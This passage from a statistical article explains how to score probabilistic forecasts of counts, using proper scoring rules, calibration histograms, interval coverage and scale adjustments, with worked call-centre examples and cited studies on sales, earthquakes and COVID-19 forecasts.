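where the sum runs over j = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Take a forecast that gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to counts of 0, 1 and 2. Its cumulative probabilities are 0.5, 0.8 and 1. If one event occurs, the score is (0.5 − 0)² + (0.8 − 1)² + 0 = 0.29. An equivalent formula is

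RPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. For the same example, this gives 0.7 − 0.41 = 0.29. If the forecast is a single number, the second term disappears and the RPS becomes the absolute error, as *A spatio-temporal approach to short-term prediction of visceral leishmaniasis diagnoses in India* notes. The RPS is therefore in units of events. (It also equals twice the quantile score averaged over all levels from 0 to 1.)

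The RPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. If the true cumulative probabilities are G(j), reporting F(j) instead raises the expected score by Σ (F(j) − G(j))².

The log score depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the count that occurred, while the RPS also depends on how far the rest of the probability was from that count. Suppose a forecast gives a 50% chance each to 99 and 101 calls, and 100 calls come in. The log score is infinite because the forecast gave 100 no chance, but the RPS is only 0.5 because all the probability was within one call of the outcome.

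The Dawid–Sebastiani score needs only the forecast's mean m and variance v:

(y − m)²/v + log v

The Dawid–Sebastiani score is (y − m)²/v + log v, where y is the observed count and m and v are the forecast mean and variance. Apart from a constant, it is twice the log score of a normal distribution with that mean and variance. If m is the true mean and V is the true variance, the expected score is V/v + log v, which is lowest at v = V. *Spatially continuous modelling of aggregated outcome data* (2026) notes that the score penalizes both bias and overconfidence. The log v term also penalizes forecasts that are too cautious. But two forecasts with the same mean and variance always get the same score, even if one has a much heavier tail.

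### The same mean with two different distributions

The expected scores of the two forecasters, when the counts really have k = 10, are as follows:

| | Busy: Poisson forecast | Busy: k = 10 forecast | Quiet: Poisson forecast | Quiet: k = 10 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the mean | 1,100 | 1,100 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Log score | 8.61 | 4.89 | 2.25 | 2.22 |
| RPS | 21.8 | 18.5 | 1.31 | 1.30 |
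| Dawid–Sebastiani score | 15.6 | 8.0 | 2.79 | 2.72 |

At the busy site, the forecasts' mean log scores differ by 3.72. Since e^3.72 is about 41, the negative binomial forecast gives the observed count about 41 times the probability that the Poisson forecast does, as a geometric average. The manager needs about two weeks of independent days for the difference in scores to reach two standard errors. At the quiet site, this takes about 11 months because the two distributions are so similar.

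The averages conceal large differences between days at the busy site:

| Observed calls | Log score, Poisson | Log score, k = 10 | RPS, Poisson | RPS, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 2.3 | 7.7 |
| 150 | 14.2 | 5.7 | 44 | 35 |
| 200 | 42.2 | 7.9 | 94 | 82 |

The Poisson forecaster has the better log score on about 38% of days, those with 85 to 117 calls, because its narrow distribution gives more probability to counts near its centre. But its advantage on those days is never much more than 1, while on a day with 200 calls its score is 34 worse.

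### When simulations never produce the observed count

Many models produce thousands of simulated counts instead of a formula for the probabilities. The obvious estimate of p(y) is the share of simulations equal to y. If no simulation equals the observed count, the estimate is zero and the log score is infinite.

Even a perfect forecaster can easily get an infinite score. Suppose the busy site's forecast consists of 1,000 draws from the true distribution. On about 3% of days, the observed count will not be among those draws. Over a 30-day month, the forecaster will more likely than not get at least one infinite score, which makes the average infinite too.

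Held and Meyer suggest two remedies. If the model first simulates a rate and then a count, the forecaster can skip the second step, calculate the full set of count probabilities for each simulated rate, and average them across the rates. Otherwise, the forecaster can smooth the simulated counts to spread some probability over the gaps. For a single count, the forecaster can estimate the RPS and the Dawid–Sebastiani score directly from the simulations, without either remedy.

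### Calibration histograms for counts

Forecasters often use the probability integral transform (PIT) to see what is wrong with a distribution, which a score doesn't show. The PIT is F(y), the forecast's cumulative probability at the observed value y. If the outcome is continuous and the forecast is correct, 10% of PIT values fall between 0 and 0.1, another 10% between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on, so their histogram is flat.

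This rule does not hold for counts, where the histogram can be uneven even if the forecast is perfect. For a product with Poisson sales averaging 0.4 a day, F(0) is 0.67, so 67% of the values are exactly 0.67 and none are lower.

One repair is to randomize. Instead of F(y), the evaluator uses

F(y − 1) + U (F(y) − F(y − 1))

where U is a random number between 0 and 1, and F(−1) is zero. A day without sales then gives a random value between 0 and 0.67, and a day with one sale gives a value between 0.67 and 0.94. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, give this formula in a general form that also covers continuous outcomes. Anyone writing code for it should check the first term. Both *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* and *pit_histogram_sample*, a help page for forecasting software, print F(y) there, which can give values above 1.

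Randomizing can give two analysts different histograms from the same data. Resin and colleagues credit Czado, Gneiting and Held (2009) with one of the versions that avoid this problem. That version spreads each observation's weight evenly over the interval from F(y − 1) to F(y). In a histogram with ten bars, a day without sales adds 0.149 to each of the first six bars and 0.105 to the seventh. Paul and Meyer's *pit* function for the statistical software R draws this version.

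A U-shaped histogram usually means that the forecasts are too narrow, because too many observations fall in both tails. For the Poisson forecaster at the busy site, 38% of days would fall in the lowest tenth and 32% in the highest, leaving 30% for the other eight bars. A hump in the middle means that the forecasts are too wide. A histogram that is high on the left indicates that the forecasts are too high, and one that is high on the right that they are too low.

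The forecasts behind a U shape may be too narrow because the forecaster assumed too little dispersion around a good mean, or because the forecast means were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Short records also produce uneven bars by chance. With 100 independent forecasts and ten bars, each bar should contain about 10 observations, give or take 3.

A flat histogram doesn't prove that a forecast is informative either. On the winter days, which have a rate of 120 if icy and 80 if dry, a forecaster who ignores the weather could correctly report an even mixture of the two Poisson distributions every day. The histogram would be flat, but the expected log score would be about 0.6 worse than for someone who knew whether there would be ice. Held and Meyer repeat the standard advice to make forecasts as sharp, or narrow, as calibration allows. A proper score measures calibration and sharpness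 together.

### Interval coverage with whole numbers

Coverage is the share of observations that fall inside a forecast interval. For the busy site, a central 90% interval from the Poisson distribution runs from 84 to 117 calls. If k = 10, that interval would contain the count on only 39% of days.

Sesay, Ngunyi and Imboga (2026), in *Probabilistic forecasting of monthly dengue cases using epidemiological and climate signals*, compared models of dengue in Freetown, Sierra Leone. Negative binomial regressions gave the narrowest intervals, but these contained far too few of the observed counts. A neural network's 90% intervals contained every observed count at the three-month horizon. If the 32 forecasts were independent, correct 90% intervals would contain every count only about 3% of the time, so the network's intervals were probably too wide. A model in which the expected count depended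 on recent counts and recent expected counts had the best log score at all three horizons.

For sparse counts, however, coverage above the stated level can be correct. If a route's daily booking requests are Poisson with a mean of 0.15, the central 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 and contains the count 99% of the time. The only sensible shorter interval, zero alone, would contain it just 86% of the time. This explains most of the excess coverage in the airline simulation in *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure*, where 90% intervals covered about 97% to 98% of counts at that rate.

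An evaluator can correct for this by comparing the observed coverage with the probability that each forecast gives to its own interval. *Distributional Forecasting of EU Asylum Applications with Dynamic Multivariate Count Models* (Zens and Bijak, 2026) uses another adjustment for one-sided limits. It counts an observation below the forecast quantile as one and an observation equal to it as a half. This works well when each possible count has a small probability, but it isn't exact for sparse counts. On the airline route, a perfect 95% quantile would have an adjusted coverage of 92.5%.

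Across the 27 EU countries, Zens and Bijak's selected forecasts had adjusted coverage of 90.4% at the 90% level and 98.7% at the 99% level one month ahead. Six months ahead, coverage at the 90% level rose to 95%, so the upper limits were too high.

### Sales, earthquakes and airline bookings

Retail data show how often the Poisson assumption fails. Kolassa tested forecasts of daily sales up to 100 days ahead, using 1,000 series from each of two European retailers. One method was a Poisson regression on the day of the week, price, trend and Christmas. Another used the same information with a negative binomial distribution. A third used all past sales on the same day of the week as the predictive distribution.

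The randomized PIT values showed that the Poisson regression missed the overdispersion. The negative binomial regression did about as well as the simple weekday method, which used no information on price or trend. The spread of past sales mattered more for calibration than the extra predictors did. Every method gave too little probability to high sales, so switching to a negative binomial distribution didn't fully fix the upper tail.

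Weekly earthquake counts show more directly how much a Poisson forecast can understate the chance of rare busy periods. Alim (2026), in *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts*, divided the Tian Shan and Pamir mountains into 17 active cells and forecast earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more over 144 weeks. There were six cases of a cell having three or more in one week. With a standard aftershock model and Poisson counts, the expected number of such cases was 0.72, too few by a factor of 8.3. If the model's probabilities were right, the chance of six or more cases would be about 1 in 10,000.

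Alim then kept the model's means but replaced the Poisson distribution with a negative binomial, using a single dispersion parameter fitted to earlier data. The expected number of busy cell-weeks rose to 4.45, which is consistent with the six observed, and the average log score improved from 0.181 to 0.171. A neural network that estimated a separate dispersion for each forecast did no better.

Six busy cell-weeks are few, and the factor of 8.3 is correspondingly uncertain. But the result held on later data, from January 2024 to September 2026, that Alim downloaded after fixing the analysis. Seven busy cell-weeks occurred, compared with 0.39 expected under the Poisson version and 4.16 under the negative binomial one. The two versions had identical Poisson deviances, because deviance uses only the mean. Part of the remaining shortfall came from the mean itself, since the model forecast only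 64% of the earthquakes in that period. (Alim's comparison between the neural network and simpler models held up less well.)

The airline simulation isolates the effect of dispersion on the log score by comparing two versions of a model that differ only in their variance. For routes with a mean rate of 0.15 and strongly overdispersed counts (k = 0.8), both versions had an MAE of 0.342, but the log score was 0.529 for the version with the larger variance and 0.552 for the other. With k = 5, the two versions were almost indistinguishable.

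In the same study's Poisson simulation, at the same mean rate, forecasting each route from its own past average gave the best MAE (0.304) but the worst log score (0.731). The proposed model, which also used data from other routes, had an MAE of 0.316 and a log score of 0.525. The exact gap in log score means little because it depends on the tiny positive rate that the simulation substituted for zero on routes without past requests.

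### Turning point forecasts into distributions

Forecasters often supply only one number for each period, so an evaluator who wants to score distributions has to construct a distribution from each number. If the numbers are means, a simple choice is a negative binomial distribution with mean f and a size parameter k estimated from the same forecaster's earlier errors at the same lead time. If they are medians, the distribution should have median f instead.

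The resulting score depends on both the forecaster's number and the evaluator's distribution. Either could cause a poor score, so a report should state who chose the dispersion and how. Forecasters should also be free to submit their own distributions.

If all forecasters share one value of k, the log score ranks them exactly as the negative binomial score for forecasts of the mean does, so adding the distribution provides no new information about them. If each forecaster has a separate k, those with larger past errors get wider distributions, and the score also reflects how well past errors predict future ones.

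The estimate of k doesn't have to be precise. At the busy site, using 5 or 20 instead of 10 raises the expected log score by less than 0.2, while assuming Poisson counts raises it by 3.7. An evaluator with only a few months of past errors can therefore get most of the improvement over a Poisson forecast.

### When proper scores disagree

Under any proper score, no forecast scores better on average than the true distribution. But real forecasts are all wrong to some degree, and different proper scores can rank wrong forecasts differently. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) stress in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that the rankings can differ even with infinite data.

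Consider a third forecaster at the busy site who has the right k but whose mean is 30% too high:

| Forecast | Log score | RPS | Quantile score at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 100, k = 10 (correct) | 4.9 | 18.5 | 4.0 |
| Mean 100, Poisson | 8.6 | 21.8 | 7.8 |
| Mean 130, k = 10 | 5.2 | 25 | 5.4 |

The forecast with the wrong mean gets a much better log score than the Poisson forecast, which has the wrong distribution, but a worse RPS. Both scores are valid, because the better forecast depends on its use. A manager who needs the expected number of calls is better off with the Poisson forecast, and one who needs enough staff on 95% of days is better off with the forecast that has the wrong mean.

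Different scores also rank the models differently in Held and Meyer's forecasts of flu-like illness in Switzerland, made up to 30 weeks ahead. One time-series model had the lowest root mean squared error but the worst Dawid–Sebastiani score, because its distributions were much too wide. Another had the second-best Dawid–Sebastiani score but the worst log score. Forecasts based only on the same calendar weeks in past years had the best Dawid–Sebastiani and log scores. The test covered just four flu seasons, so the small gaps between some methods could easily be due to chance. Held and Meyer recommend reporting several scores.

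Waghmare and Ziegel reply that disagreement is unavoidable when comparing imperfect forecasts, and that the evaluator should choose a score that suits the application. Zens and Bijak did this for asylum applications, where being unprepared for a surge can be much worse than keeping spare beds. They compared 57 models using the log score, the RPS, the quantile score at 95%, and an upper-tail score that adds up quantile scores from the 90% to the 99.9% level. The same model did best on all four scores in only three of the 27 countries.

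The best models lowered the RPS by about 10% on average, the 95% quantile score by 25% and the upper-tail score by 23%, compared with a simple Poisson model whose log rate followed a random walk. These gains are probably overstated, because Zens and Bijak chose the best model for each country and score using the same 100 forecasts they used to measure the gain. With 57 models to choose from, part of the best model's gain will usually be luck. The larger gains in the upper tail are still plausible, because many of the winning models allowed for periods of unusually high volatility.

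A more specific objection to the RPS is that it barely penalizes a forecaster for misjudging the chance of rare extremes. At the busy site, the Poisson forecaster's RPS exceeds the correct forecaster's by about 12 calls on a day with 200 calls, and the gap never grows beyond about 13, however many calls come in. Or suppose two forecasters agree except about the chance of a day with 400 calls, which one puts at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in a million. If the first is right, the second's expected RPS is worse by only about 0.0003 calls. Even on a day with 400 calls, their RPS values are both about 280 and differ by only about 0.6, whereas their log scores are 6.9 and 13.8.

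If extremes matter, the evaluator can add an upper-tail score, or compare the number of busy periods with the number the forecasts implied, as Alim did. Scoring only the extreme days would be a mistake, because it would reward forecasters who always predict a disaster.

The log score has the opposite weakness. In *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence*, Choi, Spencer and Dey (2026) give an example in which 80% of observations come from a standard normal distribution and the rest from one with the same centre but ten times the spread. The log score can rank a heavy-tailed model centred in the wrong place above a normal model that fits the main group exactly, because the result is determined by a few extreme observations to which the normal model gives almost no probability.

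A proposed family of proper scores limits the influence of any single observation. One member is p(y) − ½ Σ p(j)², where p(j) is the forecast probability of j events, y is the observed count, and higher scores are better. Whether a forecast gave a 200-call day a probability of 1 in 3,000 or 1 in a billion billion hardly affects this score. That is useful if extreme counts are likely to be recording errors. For an emergency line, where they are real calls, the evaluator needs a score that distinguishes between those two forecasts.

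## Comparing forecasts across low and high arrival rates

A service that runs both call sites will probably want a single measure of forecast accuracy. If it averages the absolute errors from the two sites, the busy site largely determines the result. With k = 10, correct forecasts have an expected MAE of 26.2 calls at the busy site and 1.84 at the quiet one, so the busy site contributes 93% of the total. With Poisson counts, its share would be 84%.

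Now suppose the forecaster starts predicting 6 calls a day at the quiet site instead of 4. That site's MAE rises 43%, to 2.63, but the total for both sites rises only 2.8%, from 28.0 to 28.8. A 5% over-forecast at the busy site would raise the total by almost as much. Over a 30-day month, the busy site's MAE has a standard error of 3.7 calls, nearly five times the increase caused by the quiet site's 50% over-forecast.

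The busy site still dominates the average when whole distributions are scored. The expected RPS of a correct forecast is half the average distance between two independent counts drawn from it, which is about σ/√π if the counts are roughly normal. This gives 18.7 and 1.33 for the two sites, close to the exact values of 18.5 and 1.30, and the busy site's share is again 93%. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, show the same effect in daily counts of pedestrians on 227 streets in Stockholm. They fitted a negative binomial regression and averaged its CRPS, the general form of the RPS. Leaving out the 20 or so observations with the highest expected counts halved the average.

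### Sort by forecast, not by outcome

The simplest remedy is to score forecasts of around 4 separately from forecasts of around 100. Grouping forecasts by the observed counts instead makes good forecasters look biased.

Suppose the quiet site's rate varies from day to day, following a gamma distribution with mean 4 and k = 10, and a forecaster somehow knows each day's rate exactly. By Bayes' rule, the average forecast on days with y calls is

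4(10 + y)/14

On days with 10 calls, the average forecast was 5.7, and on days with none it was 2.9. The forecaster seems to underpredict busy days and overpredict quiet ones. If the evaluator groups the same days by forecast instead, the apparent bias disappears, because days with a forecast of 5.7 have 5.7 calls on average.

Tichy (2023) works through the general case for Poisson sales in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*. Many high counts arise by chance from more moderate rates, so a good forecast will usually have been below them. Products that sold nothing were almost always over-forecast, because expected sales are never negative and almost never exactly zero. Whether a given count is above or below a good forecast also depends on the setting. Ten sales in a day would probably be above the forecast for luxury cars at a small dealer but below it for bottles of orange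 juice at a supermarket.

The effect is strong enough to reward deliberately bad forecasts. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. One forecaster knew the predictable part, another always forecast the long-run average, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to the first forecaster's number.

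| Forecaster | MAE, all outcomes | MAE, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the predictable part | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

An emergency service that reviews its forecasts only after terrible days is using the right-hand column.

### Grading each group against a reference

After grouping the forecasts properly, the evaluator still has to decide whether an error of 1.8 at a rate of 4 is as good as an error of 26 at a rate of 100. Tichy and colleagues express this judgment as a grade.

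They begin by grouping forecasts on a logarithmic scale, usually with five groups for each factor of ten. Forecasts from about 3.2 to 5.0 then form one group and those from 79 to 126 another. Next, they choose a variance for each grade at a rate of 10, from 10 for "perfect" (Poisson) to 136 for "unacceptable". They extend each grade to other rates with the formula

variance = μ + fμ^1.5

where f is set by the grade's variance at 10. At the two call sites, this gives:

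| Grade | Rate 4 | Rate 10 | Rate 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| Excellent | 6.0 | 18 | 353 |
| Good | 8.0 | 26 | 606 |
| OK | 10.8 | 37 | 954 |
| Fair | 13.6 | 48 | 1,302 |
| Insufficient | 19.9 | 73 | 2,092 |
| Unacceptable | 35.9 | 136 | 4,084 |

For each group, they calculate the score that a Poisson forecast would get if the counts had each of these variances. They place the actual score between these reference values on a scale from 0% (unacceptable) to 100% (perfect). They then average the results over the groups, weighting each group by its number of observations. They rate bias separately in the same way.

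The grades for several forecasts of the M5 retail sales data were:

| Forecast | Noise rating (from the RPS) | Bias rating | Bias ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 66% | 88% | 0.990 |
| Average of the last four same weekdays | 57% | 53% | 0.963 |
| Yesterday's sales | 41% | 37% | 1.000 |
| The same number for every product and day | 16% | 71% | 0.963 |

Using yesterday's sales as the forecast gives an almost perfect bias ratio but the worst bias rating. This forecast is too high after an unusually good day and too low after a day without sales. These errors cancel in the total but not within the groups.

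The grades can also reverse a comparison between departments. For the boosted trees, MAE as a share of mean sales was lower in Foods 3 (57%) than in Household 1 (66%), but Household 1 had the better noise rating (76% against 65%) because its products sell more slowly. Hobbies 2 most needed attention, with total forecasts 14% below total sales.

Tichy and colleagues then graded their company's next-day forecasts for Sainsbury's in October 2023, covering more than 250 million combinations of product, store and day. The noise rating was 85% and the bias rating 79%. The MAE ranged from 37% of mean sales for fresh food to 75% for non-food products, but the noise ratings were much closer, at 89% and 79%. Before grading, they removed cases where a product with a forecast of 20 or more sold nothing, reasoning that it must have been out of stock. This selects cases by their outcome, but it is defensible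 because a Poisson count with a mean of 20 is zero about twice in a billion days.

Much of the scheme is a matter of choice. Tichy and colleagues picked the reference values so that one constant forecast for the whole M5 dataset would rate as "insufficient" on most measures. They chose the exponent of 1.5 as a compromise between noise that is independent across sales (exponent 1) and noise that all sales share (exponent 2). In the scheme's favour, the scores of real retail forecasts closely followed the resulting curves across several orders of magnitude.

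The exponent may not suit other services, however. If both call sites have k = 10, a forecaster who always predicts the true mean faces a variance of 5.6 at the quiet site and 1,100 at the busy site. The first is better than "excellent" and the second is between "OK" and "fair", even though the rate is equally uncertain at both sites in percentage terms. A service that has its own estimate of the variance law should build the references from that estimate.

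In a commentary published with a practitioners' article by Tichy (2024), Stefan de Kok says the curves for grades below "perfect" are "even more arbitrary" than the Poisson curve, and proposes a simple range from a naive forecast to an estimated best one. De Kok also points out that the difficulty of forecasting demand depends on more than volume. A product that sells 100 units on rare, irregular days is much harder to predict than one that sells 100 every day, but on some days both can have a forecast of 100 and so land in the same group. De Kok's broader objection is that a measure of forecasts shouldn't assume any distribution. This is less convincing, because comparing raw errors across rates also assumes something, that the same error is achievable at every rate.

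### Transforming the counts before scoring

Another approach is to measure errors on a different scale by applying a smooth function g to the counts. Near the mean, g(Y) is approximately g(μ) + g′(μ)(Y − μ), so its standard deviation is about g′(μ)σ. This is the same at every rate only if the slope g′(μ) is proportional to 1/σ.

If the variance is cμ, then 1/σ is proportional to 1/√μ, which is the slope of the square root apart from a constant. If the variance is cμ², then 1/σ is proportional to 1/μ, the slope of the logarithm. The square root therefore suits Poisson counts and the logarithm suits counts whose whole rate rises or falls by some percentage. For the negative binomial variance μ + μ²/k, the same reasoning gives

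g(y) = 2√k arsinh(√(y/k))

where arsinh is the inverse hyperbolic sine. This function behaves like a square root at low counts and a logarithm at high ones, and it has no difficulty with zeros.

| Scale | Standard deviation, busy site | Standard deviation, quiet site | Busy site's share of expected RPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 33.2 | 2.4 | 93% |
| Square root | 1.66 | 0.59 | 74% |
| Logarithm of count plus one | 0.33 | 0.47 | 41% |
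| Inverse hyperbolic sine, k = 10 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The figures for the transformed scales are approximate, particularly at the quiet site, where the counts spread widely relative to their mean.

The evaluator has to transform the whole forecast distribution, for example by taking the logarithm of every simulated count. The logarithm of the median is the median of the transformed distribution, and the same holds for other quantiles but not for the mean. At the quiet site, the logarithm of the count plus one averages 1.486, which corresponds to 3.4 calls rather than the mean of 4. At the busy site, the average corresponds to about 95 calls rather than 100. Squared error on the logarithmic scale would therefore reward forecasts that are too low at both sites, as it did for bike-sharing in Shanghai.

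Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, show that taking the logarithm of the CRPS, instead of the counts, makes the score improper. In their example, a forecaster gets the best expected score by understating the spread by 10%. The log score doesn't depend on the scale used for the counts, because relabelling the counts doesn't change their probabilities.

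### Re-scoring Europe's COVID-19 forecasts

Bosse and colleagues tested transformations on data from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts of cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead. They used forecasts for 32 countries submitted between March 2021 and December 2022, from the seven models that were entered regularly. Each forecast consisted of 23 quantiles, which they scored with the weighted interval score, an approximation of the CRPS. They then added one to every count and quantile, took logarithms and scored the forecasts again.

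For a single country and week, the models ranked mostly the same on both scales, but when scores were averaged over many countries and weeks, their relative performance differed considerably between scales, and more so for forecasts further ahead. The Hub's combined forecast ranked first on both scales. Among the case forecasts, the ILM-EKF model did better on the logarithmic scale because its frequent overshooting was penalized less. The Hub's simple baseline model did worse because it often gave substantial probability to zero cases, which makes a forecast extremely wide in relative terms.

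On the original scale, models received the largest penalties when they predicted further growth after a wave had already peaked, as in Germany in May 2022. Taking logarithms gave more weight to failures to predict an upswing from low numbers, as in July 2021. Over t weeks, the error in the logarithm equals t times the error in the average growth rate, so underestimating growth produces the same size of error as overestimating it by the same amount. In raw counts, if the growth rate is wrong by 0.1 a week for four weeks, the absolute error from guessing too low is about two thirds of the error from guessing too high.

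Bosse and colleagues also checked whether the logarithm was the right choice. The score on the original scale grew in proportion to the median forecast raised to a power of 0.83 to 0.89, depending on the target and lead time. That range is closer to 1, which the logarithm would fit exactly, than to 0.5, which the square root would fit. For case forecasts two weeks ahead, expected scores at medians of 10 and 100,000 differed by a factor of about 2 after taking logarithms, compared with more than 10 after taking square roots.

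The constant added for zeros can change the result a great deal. With a constant of 0.001, the smallest countries received the most weight, while with a constant ten times the median count the weights looked much as they did without a transformation. The call sites show why. Compare a day without calls at the quiet site, after a forecast of 4, with a day of 50 calls at the busy site, after a forecast of 100:

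| Constant added | Error in logarithm, 0 calls against 4 | Error in logarithm, 50 calls against 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8.3 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.61 |

About one day in 29 at the quiet site has no calls, so with the smallest constant those days would determine much of the result of the comparison. The evaluator should choose the constant before seeing the scores.

To isolate the effect of the logarithm, Bosse and colleagues removed anomalous observations (about 13% of the total) and a few wildly wrong forecasts. They say that an ordinary evaluation should usually keep such forecasts.

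### Dividing by demand or by a naive forecast's error

Businesses more often divide the error by a measure of the series' size, most commonly mean demand. Dividing the total error of both call sites by their total calls gives 27%, but the busy site still contributes 93% of the error, so only the units have changed. Dividing separately gives 26% at the busy site and 46% at the quiet one, even though both forecasts are correct. Averaging these percentages would give the quiet site more weight and repeat the bias against slow sellers seen in the M5 experiment.

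*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) notes that the ratio is undefined if a series has no events in the test period. For a product with Poisson sales averaging 0.1 a day, this happens in 6% of four-week tests. Leaving such products out would again select products by outcome, since all of them were over-forecast. Dividing by mean demand from an earlier period avoids this, although the earlier mean can also be zero.

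The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) instead divides by the past error of a naive forecast that repeats the previous period's count. In *Another Look at Forecast Accuracy Metrics for Intermittent Demand*, Hyndman (2006) argued that MASE should become the standard measure for comparing accuracy across series. The measure works well when the daily counts are independent. A correct forecast then has an expected MASE of 0.71 at both call sites, and forecasting 6 instead of 4 at the quiet site raises that site's MASE to 1.01.

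Intermittent series, in which most periods have no events, are more troublesome because a forecast of zero can still get the best MASE, as explained earlier. According to *Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations* (2022), the M5 competition instead used a version with squared errors. That version rewards forecasts of the mean, but both versions depend on the history of the series. Prestwich and colleagues point out that two products with identical forecasts and identical demand in the test period can have different MASEs because their earlier sales differed.

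The divisor can also be zero, as *A New Metric for Lumpy and Intermittent Demand Forecasts* (2020) warns. This happens whenever all past counts are equal, and a product with Poisson sales averaging 0.05 a day has a 25% chance of selling nothing in a four-week history. A tiny divisor may be worse, because nothing alerts the evaluator to it. Suppose a product sold one unit in the past 100 days, then sells one unit on each of three days in the next 28, and the forecast was a constant 0.1 a day. Its MASE is about 9, so it adds as much to a simple average as 13 correctly forecast products with a MASE of 0.71 each.

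Comparing each error with the naive forecast's error on the same day is even less practical. If daily sales are Poisson with a mean of 0.1, two consecutive days have equal sales 83% of the time, so the naive error is usually zero.

### A scale-invariant score for distributions

Bolin and Wallin put the adjustment for scale inside the score. Written so that lower is better, their scaled CRPS is

E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ log E|X − X′|

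where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast and y is the observed count. The first term divides the average miss by the spread that the forecaster expected. On its own, this would reward forecasters for claiming to be very uncertain, so the second term charges them for a wide distribution. The result is a proper score.

A score is locally scale invariant if a small error, proportional to the spread of the outcomes, worsens the score by the same amount at every scale. Suppose a forecaster's distribution is half a standard deviation too high at each call site. In the normal approximation, this raises the expected RPS by 2.3 calls at the busy site and 0.17 at the quiet one, but raises the scaled score by 0.06 at both. The formal definition covers distributions that differ only in centre and spread, which excludes the negative binomial, but the scaled score also weighted the Stockholm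 streets more evenly.

Equal weights can make the better model easier to find. In 500 simulated series whose volatility changed over time, Bolin and Wallin found that the scaled score ranked the correct model above slightly wrong ones about as often as the log score, and considerably more often than the CRPS. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) extends the idea to extremes such as heavy rainfall at different locations.

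Dividing by the forecast's spread again causes problems for sparse counts. The scaled score is undefined when the spread is zero, as it is for a single-number forecast or a set of identical simulated counts. If the forecast is Poisson with a mean of 0.01, 100 simulated counts will all be zero 37% of the time. Even with exact probabilities, a single event at that rate makes the first term about 50, compared with an average of 1 for a correct forecast, so a few rare events on the slowest series can dominate the overall score. Bolin and Wallin suggest adding a small constant to the spread inside the logarithm and adjusting the first term to match, but they don't specify the constant's value. Bosse and colleagues object that the scaled score is also hard to interpret, whereas an error in the logarithm is roughly a percentage error.

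### Should high counts matter more?

Some forecasters want series with high counts to dominate the average score. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, acknowledge that large US states and weeks of high activity dominate average absolute errors in COVID-19 forecasts, and defend this. They argue that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should be penalized more than forecasting 2 when 4 occur, although the percentage error is the same. Bolin and Wallin favour scaled scores, but also point out that if everyone in a country has the same risk of a disease, weighting counties equally gives a person in a small county more weight than a person in a large one.

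Bosse and colleagues reply that decision-makers may care most about when numbers start to rise from a low level, which has little effect on absolute errors. They also argue that relative errors are less sensitive to outliers and better reflect consistent performance across places and times. The textbook chapter *Error measures* makes a similar point about retail, where a slow-selling product may matter as much as a fast-selling one, or more.

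How to combine errors across series depends on the purpose of the comparison. If an error of one unit does about the same harm in any series, as with hospital beds that a region can move between towns, the evaluator should add up errors in the original units and let the large series dominate. If the aim is to choose a forecasting method for new sites, or to find out which sites have poor forecasts, each series is a separate test of the method and should count about equally. For early warning of outbreaks, the logarithmic scale is more useful, because a doubling from 10 cases to 20 may call for the same response as a doubling from 1,000 to 2,000.

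However, the size of a count is often a poor guide to its importance. Two unexpected calls may strain a rural ambulance station with one crew more than twenty would strain a city station. The service can instead set the weights explicitly, dividing each site's MAE by a reference error fixed in advance and then weighting the sites by importance. With equal weights, forecasting 6 instead of 4 at the quiet site raises the combined figure by 21%. If the service decides that the busy site matters five times as much, the same mistake raises it by 7%.

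## Measuring skill and testing whether a difference is real

An MAE of 28 calls at the busy site is hard to judge on its own. A skill score compares it with the error of a simpler reference forecast and gives the improvement as a proportion:

skill score = 1 − S/S_ref

Here S is the forecast's average score and S_ref is the reference's, with lower scores better. A skill score of zero means the forecast did as well as the reference, and a negative one means it did worse. A skill score of 1 would require predicting every count exactly. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, objects that this standard makes forecasters seem to have room for improvement even when they have used all the available information.

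### Noise limits the skill score

Suppose the busy site's true daily mean varies around 100 with a standard deviation of 15. Compare a forecaster who knows each day's mean exactly with a reference forecast of 100 every day. With Poisson noise, the error variance is 100 for the perfect forecast and 100 + 225 = 325 for the reference. If the errors are roughly normal, the MAE is proportional to their standard deviation, so the skill score is 1 − √(100/325), or 45%. With k = 10, the variances are about 1,120 and 1,350, and the skill score is only 9%.

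The table also covers the quiet site, assuming that its true mean varies by the same 15%:

| Skill of a perfect forecast | Busy, Poisson | Busy, k = 10 | Quiet, Poisson | Quiet, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By MAE (approximate) | 45% | 9% | 4% | 3% |
| By squared error | 69% | 17% | 8% | 6% |

All eight figures are for a forecaster who knows each day's true mean. A skill score of 9% could therefore be the best possible at one site and poor at another. Skill scores based on different measures aren't comparable either.

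A fairer measure is the share of the achievable improvement:

(S_ref − S)/(S_ref − S_best)

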